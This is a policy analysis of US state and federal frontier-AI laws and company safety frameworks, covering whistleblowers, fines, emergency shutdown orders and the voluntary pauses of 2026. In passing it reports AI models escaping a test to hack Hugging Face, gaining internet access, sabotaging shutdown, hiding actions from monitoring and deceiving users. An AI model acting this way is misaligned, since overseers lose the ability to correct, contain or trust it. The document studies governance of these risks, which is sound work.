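All these channels depend on the company's honesty, so it matters whether an employee can safely report what the company has left out. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who gives information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee is protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

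The second ground is more important because California's general whistleblower law already protects employees of any company who report suspected violations to the government. A company can comply with SB 53 and still do something dangerous, because the law does not require its safeguards to be good enough. SB 53 protects an employee who reports such a danger even if no rule forbids it.

This protection covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A biosecurity tester clearly qualifies, but a sales engineer who happens to see an alarming test result has to rely on the general law. Gluck describes the protection as extending to contractors, but the definition mentions only employees. This limit matters because the industry gives much of its testing to outside firms.

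The whistleblower part of SB 53 has its own, slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident. It covers foundation models below the frontier threshold and includes thefts of weights that lead only to property damage. Companies do not have to report these extra incidents, but the whistleblower protections also cover employees whose job is to prevent them.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation, and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. In court, the employee need only show that speaking up contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. This greatly helps employees, because a company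 can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

Illinois adopted most of these provisions. The text before final passage nearly matches California's, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists enhanced internal reporting among the law's distinctive features. Unlike California's law, that text protects employees' reports to the state emergency agency. It also omits California's rules on proof and attorney's fees, so an employee might have a harder time in court.

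The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision, as Gluck notes, but New York's general law already protects employees, former employees and many contractors who report either a violation or a substantial danger to public health or safety. That law does not give them an anonymous channel inside the company or monthly updates on an investigation.

The federal sponsors at first planned to use their June draft to turn the leading state whistleblower laws into national standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026). Employees and independent contractors who suffered retaliation for reporting a violation of federal AI law would have been entitled to their jobs back, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal costs, according to the office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial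 Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The draft covered more people than SB 53 does, though the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it did not require companies to notify employees of their rights or provide an anonymous reporting channel.

The FRONTIER Act dropped the whistleblower provision. Under the bill, any member of the public, including an employee, could report a critical safety incident to the under secretary, but employees would have no protection from being dismissed afterwards. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the omission odd for this reason and suggests restoring the June language. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no avenue to report a violation, which is not quite right given that employees could report these incidents.

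State protections for individual employees might survive the bill, because its ban on state rules covers incident reporting "by a developer". But an employee in Texas or Washington could not count on California's law, and the federal office would have no investigators to find what a company had concealed. Congress could restore the June provision and extend it, as California did, to dangers that break no federal rule. Without that extension, an employee who warned the government about a legal but reckless experiment would still have no federal protection.

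## Penalties and the power to stop a model

An official who finds that a company has broken one of the three state laws can ask a court to fine the company, but cannot order it to withdraw a model or delay a release. The FRONTIER Act would give the secretary of commerce that power and raise the fines for breaches that last more than a day.

### Fines

California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The text that AGORA reproduces lists four violations: failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) repeats this list but allows up to $3 million for each violation after the first. Illinois uses New York's amounts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Only the attorney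 general can sue for these fines.

Legislators in California and New York had planned much larger fines. Amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York's June 2025 text allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the 2026 rewrite cut these to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. SB 1047 instead based fines on the cost of the computing used to train the model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could be up to 10% of that cost, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $140 million of computing to train, the maximum fines would be $14 million and $42 million.

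A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so it would rarely delay an important release because of the fine alone. A lawsuit could still hurt the company by exposing internal documents or alarming its customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed fines based on revenue, according to Leodex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models*. A fine of 1% of revenue would be $500 million for the same company.

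The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation. The fines would apply to every frontier developer, including small ones that the main state fines do not reach. Under the House text, the US attorney general and any state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports could sue. Either could also ask for an injunction, a court order to comply.

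A state could not sue over a violation while a federal case about it was pending, and a federal case would pause any state case already under way. The state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a company might therefore take over the case and settle it for a small penalty.

### A ten-day breach

The table gives the highest possible fine in a hypothetical case. A large developer promises in its framework to filter questions about nerve agents, but leaves the filter off for ten days. It has never broken the law before.

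| Text | If the ten days are one violation | If each day is a violation |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $10 million |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million | $28 million |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | $10 million | $280 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Not possible under the text | $10 million |

The $28 million is $1 million for the first day plus $3 million for each of the other nine days. The state laws don't specify how to count a continuing breach, and an attorney general could propose other methods, such as counting each broken promise in the framework.

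One provision of Illinois's law suggests that its main fines are not daily. It sets a separate penalty of up to $1,000 a day for failing to file or correct a registration statement, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. A company could argue that legislators would have made the other fines daily too if they had wanted to. If so, the maximum for the ten days is $1 million.

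The Future of Privacy Forum suggested that the June federal draft, which also counted by the day, might be less strict than the state laws because those laws do not clearly limit the penalty for a continuing violation to $1 million a day. That could be true if a court divided a short breach into many violations, but the federal method is probably much stricter for a long breach. If the company left the filter off for 100 days, the federal maximum would be $100 million, while a state court might still find only one violation.

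### Can victims sue?

None of the enacted laws or pending federal bills clearly lets victims sue a developer for breaking its safety duties. New York expressly rules out such suits, and McDermott notes that Illinois provides no right to bring them. California lets only the attorney general recover fines, although employees who suffer retaliation can bring their own cases. In Illinois, fines go to a special state fund rather than to victims.

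In an ordinary negligence suit, a broken safety promise might help victims show that the company was careless. New York's law preserves the company's right to argue that another person or cause was responsible. In a case about a terrorist attack, the company would blame the terrorist, and the court would have to decide how much the company's own carelessness had contributed.

Apart from the narrow claim against licensed verifiers, the FRONTIER Act would give injured people no new right to sue, even against the developer.

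### State officials cannot halt a release

None of the three state laws lets an official suspend a model. If California's emergency office received a report that a company was about to release a model capable of designing a pathogen, it could pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The attorney general could sue if the company had broken its framework, but SB 53 would give the state no grounds to object if the framework allowed the release.

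Illinois comes closest to a ban. From January 2027, a large developer generally may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current registration statement. But the statement covers ownership and business information, not safety. A company that ignored the rule for a year would owe at most $365,000 in daily fines.

Courts have wider powers. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which allow injunctions. New York's attorney general can also seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly breaks the law. A judge could order a company to keep a model offline until it published a missing report, but the state would first have to persuade the judge, and the process would take longer than an official's order.

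SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to consider whether a sudden stop might disrupt critical infrastructure. The final bill would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down any computers customers were using for such models. An early version, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), already required these companies to assess whether prospective customers planned to deploy a covered model.

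Under SB 1047, the company would have controlled the kill switch. The bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown, although the attorney general could have asked a court to order one.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary might use this power if, for example, a licensed verifier warned that a company's model could guide amateurs through making a dangerous virus and that its safeguards had failed.

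On 1 June, the secretary serves the company with a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. The secretary only has to determine, on a preliminary basis, that the risk is imminent. Normally the secretary must first warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary can skip this by explaining in writing why there was no time. The order must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them.

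The company has until 11 June to request a hearing. The secretary must show the company the information behind the order, demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it, and then decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The secretary, who ordered the model stopped, may also choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision.

The provisional order expires after 45 days, by 16 July. To keep the restrictions in place, the secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding of imminent risk and the facts supporting it. If the secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them. But the bill does not require the secretary to publish any, so a final order might contain no technical assessment.

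A final order issued on 12 July expires on 10 October, 90 days later. The secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but every renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time. The company can ask the secretary to lift the order, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. The secretary must lift any part of the order that is not needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk. If blocking questions about viruses would be enough to prevent the risk, the company should be able to get the rest of the model back online.

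The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The court must move quickly and can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order remains in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

Courts cannot review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one. If the secretary lets the provisional order expire, the company may never get a ruling on whether the order was lawful. The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency section, or the secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. The exception does not clearly cover a claim that the secretary used a lawful power to punish a company for its political speech, though courts are reluctant to read a statute as blocking constitutional claims.

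### How far an order reaches

The power may be broader than its name suggests. The bill treats a catastrophic risk as imminent if the risk is "present or impending". Read literally, that would allow an order as soon as the risk was foreseeable and material, even if any disaster was years away. A company would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless. Congress could settle the question by requiring that the harm itself be likely to occur soon.

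An order also covers modified versions of the model, including those the company has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. The company therefore could not use the distillation loophole in the compute threshold to replace a suspended model with a small imitation.

An order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. An unrelated company that had already downloaded the weights, or had trained a new model on saved outputs, would not have to stop.

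Anyone who disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A person who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to do so, could also go to prison for up to ten years. The threat of prison would give executives who might treat a state fine as a business expense a personal reason to obey.

### The limit on other federal powers

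The same section would bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the grounds that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask the Washington court to block any action that broke this rule.

The government has already restricted AI models without an emergency-order procedure. In *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (July 2026), a news report on his office's website, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, noted that the Commerce Department had used export-control powers to limit access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department would have to follow the steps for an emergency order before limiting access on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

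The rule does not cover a restriction meant to keep a model from foreign spies, or one that addresses a danger too small or too distant to count as an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who want to avoid the hearing and the time limits therefore have an incentive to give a different reason or describe the danger as less serious. But the rule applies if imminent catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the reason, so a court could look beyond the official explanation.

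### Other federal proposals

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give the power to stop a model to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency. Companies would also have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend individual accounts. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year, so it leaves out models used only internally.

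| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| What allows an order | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Time limit | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | None |
| When a court can review it | After a final order | Immediately |
| Highest fine for disobeying | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |
| Prison | Up to ten years | No |

Incidents under the AI Kill Switch Act include a model sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing goals its developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. These thresholds are far lower than those for a catastrophic risk, but the department would have to wait for an incident before stopping a model. It could not stop the virus model in the example based only on tests of what that model could do.

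The bill also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from a test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have allowed an order in response to the incident that prompted it. The better reading is that a model attacking another company's computers is no longer in a test, but the sponsors should make that explicit.

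If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act unchanged, they would conflict. The FRONTIER Act's limit on other federal powers applies unless another law expressly refers to it, and the Kill Switch Act does not. A company under a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that only the secretary of commerce had the power to issue it.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require every developer of an advanced system to submit it for federal testing before deployment. A company that released a system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Because the bill requires only participation, a company might still be able to release a model that did badly in testing. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, cites the bill alongside the FRONTIER Act as evidence of bipartisan momentum.

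OpenAI's proposals for a federal law have a similar weakness. They would require an evaluation before release, but Khan points out that the evaluator could not block the model, and that the company could release it if the evaluation missed a deadline. An understaffed testing office would then have little effect. If the law instead firmly banned release until testing was complete, a shortage of staff would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones.

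The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives officials few options between a fine and an emergency order. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* objects that officials would learn about many small incidents but could "only act on large events". Representative Trahan's November revisions would reportedly add corrective orders, which could require a company to fix a weak safeguard before the danger became imminent. These would be useful when a verifier found a company's safeguards inadequate and the company refused to improve them. Corrective orders would probably be more common than shutdowns, so companies would also need a quick way to challenge mistaken orders.

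The outline of the SAFE AI Act includes a limited emergency power, which made the act the third bipartisan House proposal in four months with some way of stopping a model.

### The dispute over a stopping power

Supporters emphasize speed because a lawsuit can take years. A company may also hesitate to stop its own model while rivals keep selling theirs. In Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), Lieu argued that the government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compared such controls to brakes, which let people drive fast because they know they can stop.

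Amodei has proposed letting the government block unsafe models before deployment, while the Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American companies less competitive.

Opponents can point to the cost of stopping a model by mistake. Suppose a model brings $200 billion in benefits a year and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. Stopping the model for 45 days would lose about $25 billion, so the stop would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of a pandemic by more than 0.25 percentage points. A secretary could not estimate so small a change from a few days of evidence.

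A narrow order that blocked only detailed questions about viruses might lose just 1% of the benefits, and would then be worthwhile if it removed a one-in-40,000 chance of a pandemic. One of the FRONTIER Act's best features is that it allows orders that apply only to certain users, uses or safeguards.

A sudden shutdown could also be dangerous. If hospitals used the model to check prescriptions, they would need a replacement within minutes. The AI Kill Switch Act tells officials to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when they write the shutdown rules, and suggests moving users to a backup system or an earlier model. The FRONTIER Act requires each order to include a timeline for compliance, but doesn't tell the secretary to consider who depends on the model. It should, because delaying a shutdown by even a few hours might prevent most of the harm it would cause.

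Political abuse is harder to prevent. The secretary is a political appointee and could stop a critic's model just before an important launch. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to consult the under secretary for AI security, who would have the technical staff, but the secretary could ignore the advice. Congress would get a copy of each order within three days, which would make abuse harder to hide. The public would see final orders, with redactions, but the bill does not require the secretary to publish provisional ones.

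The main weakness is therefore the 45 days without court review. An emergency order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days. Congress could let a court review a provisional order within a week while leaving it in force. The government could then still act immediately, and a company with strong evidence of abuse would not have to wait until its launch had failed.

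Supporters of a detailed law can reply that the government has power over AI even without one, since officials have already restricted models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Politico, these abrupt restrictions made other governments wary of relying on American AI, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked diplomats to push back against talk of an American "kill switch". A law with time limits and a right to a hearing might reassure those governments more than improvised orders do. This is a good argument for replacing the existing powers, as the FRONTIER Act partly does, but a weaker one for adding a new power alongside them.

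The power to stop a model works best before release, because no order can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The voluntary arrangement under the June 2026 executive order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. That could be enough time to find a serious danger and issue a provisional order, but a company that expected an order could decline to take part.

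## What AI companies have promised voluntarily

In 2026, OpenAI twice paused part of its training, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. No official order or American law required these pauses.

A commitment is voluntary if the company that made it can change it without anyone else's permission. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect. This is stricter than California's SB 53, which allows 30 days after a change.

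Anthropic also arranges its own compliance checks. About once a year it hires an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. If an employee reports a breach, the company investigates, corrects what it finds and tells the board about any serious safety risk. It can choose whether to inform the public. Under SB 53, by contrast, the attorney general can investigate a company that breaks its published framework and ask a court to fine it.

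### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden White House. They agreed to have their own staff and outside experts test models before release, to protect unreleased weights, and to publish what their models could and could not do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The promises included no danger thresholds, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

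The company policies that followed were more specific. Their central idea, which the testing organization METR helped develop, is that a company should name dangerous abilities in advance and decide what it will do if a model acquires them. A limit is easier to agree on before a finished product is waiting for release.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with the Preparedness Framework, a "living document" that rated models from low to critical in four areas of risk. Only models rated medium or lower with safeguards in place could be released. Google DeepMind (2024) published its Frontier Safety Framework in May, with thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

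In the Seoul commitments of the same month, companies jointly promised to follow this practice. They agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk by a summit in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Many signatories missed the deadline. In late 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with published policies, so at least eight of the 20 signatories were not on the list.

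### Five company policies

| Company | Version | Main risks | How it sets thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | By what a model can do and how far people rely on it |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Two levels of ability, High and Critical |
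| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and loss of control | "Critical capability levels", with lower warning levels in some areas |
| Meta | 2, April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | By the catastrophic outcomes a model could lead to |
| xAI | June 2026 | Misuse and loss of control | By how a model behaves as well as what it can do |

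Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, two for weapons, one for sabotage and one for research. A model crosses the sabotage threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has access to sensitive systems, and it could plausibly do hidden damage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The company would also treat the research threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible reason.

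For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model could automate research, Anthropic would log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of sabotage, among other measures. The much more demanding recommendation for the industry is that a developer should make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

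Anthropic makes an exception for times when it is ahead. It promises to delay development if it has a model that crosses the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company releases a model that reaches the High level of ability in any of the framework's three areas. At the Critical level, the company also needs safeguards during development and must halt further work until it has specified adequate ones. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, but the company was still using the High and Critical levels in September.

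OpenAI can also relax its requirements in response to a competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to confirm that the overall danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

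When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a review of the safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The February 2025 version said that the company's adoption of these protections might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced a February 2025 policy under which the company was to withhold high-risk models and stop developing critical-risk ones. Under that policy, a model counted as dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that gave no more help than a rival's would not have met this test, so the definition of danger included an exception for competition.

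xAI's policy relies more on how a model behaves. xAI (2026) sorts behaviors into abuse potential, such as how easily users can get around safeguards, "concerning propensities" such as deceiving users, and abilities with both good and harmful uses. Its August 2025 policy gave a figure: a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions in a test. This measures how often the safeguards fail, not how much damage an answer could do. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The same policy described its thresholds as ones that xAI (2025) "may utilize", which hardly amounts to a promise.

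### How the promises have changed

Anthropic made the most important retreat in February 2026. In the previous version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research group in Oxford and London, explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with the plans and recommendations described above.

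Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. This argument is reasonable for a small company among many reckless ones, but weaker for a market leader whose pause would slow development of the most advanced models. When Anthropic changed the rule, it conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

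The clauses about competitors in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies also mean that if every company waits for the others, none has to act. A law can prevent this because it binds them all from the same day.

Smaller changes show how easily a company can adjust a rule that is about to become a burden. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard, which no longer required it to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left it to the company's terms of service.

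Fortune contrasted OpenAI's willingness to release high-risk models with its earlier refusal to release anything above medium risk. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rule rated the risk remaining after safeguards, while the new one rates the model's abilities before safeguards are applied. A critic's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible, but said the text "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

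Companies have also tightened their policies. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some models it uses only internally. In each report, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks and say when it considers a risk high in absolute terms, even if rivals pose the same risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a report.

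Google DeepMind added warning levels below its main thresholds in April 2026 and raised one of its security standards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, concludes that this is an improvement but that the policy still relies on internal judgment "with limited external accountability". Meta's new policy covers the risk of loss of control, which its first policy left out.

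### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced its first pause, a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The pause fits the framework's rule on halting work at the Critical level.

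On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI delayed Astra briefly, strengthened its safeguards and released it that month.

At a staff meeting, Sam Altman then raised the possibility of a joint pause with rival companies, though agreement with them looked difficult, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI soon paused alone again, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the containment and monitoring the company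 now uses, including reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

OpenAI's two training pauses are the best evidence that voluntary rules can affect what a company does. OpenAI acted within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, while California's attorney general did not sue until November. But the pauses together lasted less than a month, and OpenAI alone decided what to stop and when to restart. Outsiders could not independently confirm that training had stopped.

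During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documents "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. It called full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration. A company could immediately promise to write such documents, but it could not make its rivals do the same.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Earlier that month, it had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

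Pausing a model's general release does not stop training or internal use. It protects the public from misuse by customers, but does much less about the risk that the model sabotages the company's own research, which is one of the dangers in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow AI development, but still calls stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

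### Biological weapons in the policies and the statute

The state laws and the company policies both cover help with biological weapons, but they describe very different amounts of harm.

| Text | Whom the model helps | Kind of weapon | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Anyone | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
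| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | Chemical or biological | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team without a world-leading specialist | New chemical or biological | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, High | People with basic relevant training | Known chemical or biological | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
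| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | Mainly new biological or chemical | The same |

OpenAI's figures come from its general definition of severe harm. Anthropic gives no number for known weapons, but says in a footnote that "catastrophic" refers to dangers such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. COVID-19 has officially killed more than 7 million people, about 140,000 times the number in the state laws.

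If a model gave a chemistry student expert-level help in making enough nerve agent to kill 80 people on a train, this would be the kind of harm the state laws cover. It would be far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and it would not destabilize any global system. The difference between the laws and the voluntary policies often matters less in practice, because a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents does so however many people the user wants to kill. It matters most for a model that can help with a small attack but not a large one. A company could conclude that such a model had crossed no threshold in its voluntary policy and release it without the filter.

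The thresholds in company policies are easier to test than the one in the statute. A company can test whether a model helps people with a science degree by giving one group of graduates the model and another group only a search engine, then having experts compare their plans. No experiment can show directly whether there is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a real attacker will harm more than 50 people, so a company has to combine its test results with guesses about how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed.

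The state laws and company commitments also use baselines to judge how much danger a model adds. The state laws use public sources other than foundation models, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Under any of these baselines, a developer can't discount a danger because a rival's latest chatbot already poses it.

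The states' list includes radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier policies also included them, but the companies' current main thresholds do not. There is a practical case for the change because a nuclear weapon requires material that no chatbot can supply, but the companies still have a legal duty to consider these weapons.

### The documents written for California

Because of these differences, a voluntary policy does not automatically satisfy SB 53's requirement to publish a framework. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves the statutory definition to separate documents. The company published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect. It covers cyberattacks, all four kinds of weapons in the statute, sabotage by AI and loss of control.

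On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its own compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for both SB 53 and a European Union code of practice. OpenAI (2026) explained that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" and that the new document applies only the relevant parts. The document's topics include incident reporting, responsibility for managing risks, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped a similar risk, persuasion, from its voluntary framework a year earlier, but the European code requires companies to assess manipulation, so regulation restored the subject.

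When a company splits its commitments between two documents, the public loses some legal protection, because SB 53 requires the company to comply only with its framework. Anthropic's promises to publish its safety goals, to delay development when it is in the lead and to let employees criticize it openly are all in its voluntary policy. In a new dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could argue that the state should judge it by its governance framework, not its Preparedness Framework.

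The voluntary policies still have some legal force because SB 53 bans misleading statements. A company could violate that ban by telling the public it was following its policy while knowingly ignoring it. It could avoid the violation by changing the policy first.

xAI took the simpler course of writing one document for both purposes. The December 2025 version of its framework declares that it complies with SB 53, and it covers risks that include, but are not limited to, the statute's catastrophic risks, according to xAI (2025). This exposes more of the company's promises to enforcement, which may be one reason to keep them vague.

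### Promises to the Trump administration

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to share powerful models with the government before release and directs agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model scores high enough to be a "covered frontier model".

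A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer may also help choose those partners. The government must protect the developer's confidential information. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), of Latham & Watkins, note that agencies had until 1 August to design the arrangement. An abandoned earlier draft would have asked for access 14 to 90 days before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

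The order imposes no legal duty on companies. A company decides whether to take part, and it could offer two days instead of the maximum thirty. The order gives officials no power to delay a release, even if they find a serious danger. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. The test also covers only hacking ability, so a model that could design a biological virus but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify.

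Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, examine models before release, techyes reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements with its predecessor in 2024. Companies have reasons to cooperate. Government testers can use classified knowledge that a company lacks, and a company that refuses may worry that the government will use other powers against it, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department has already used on Anthropic's models.

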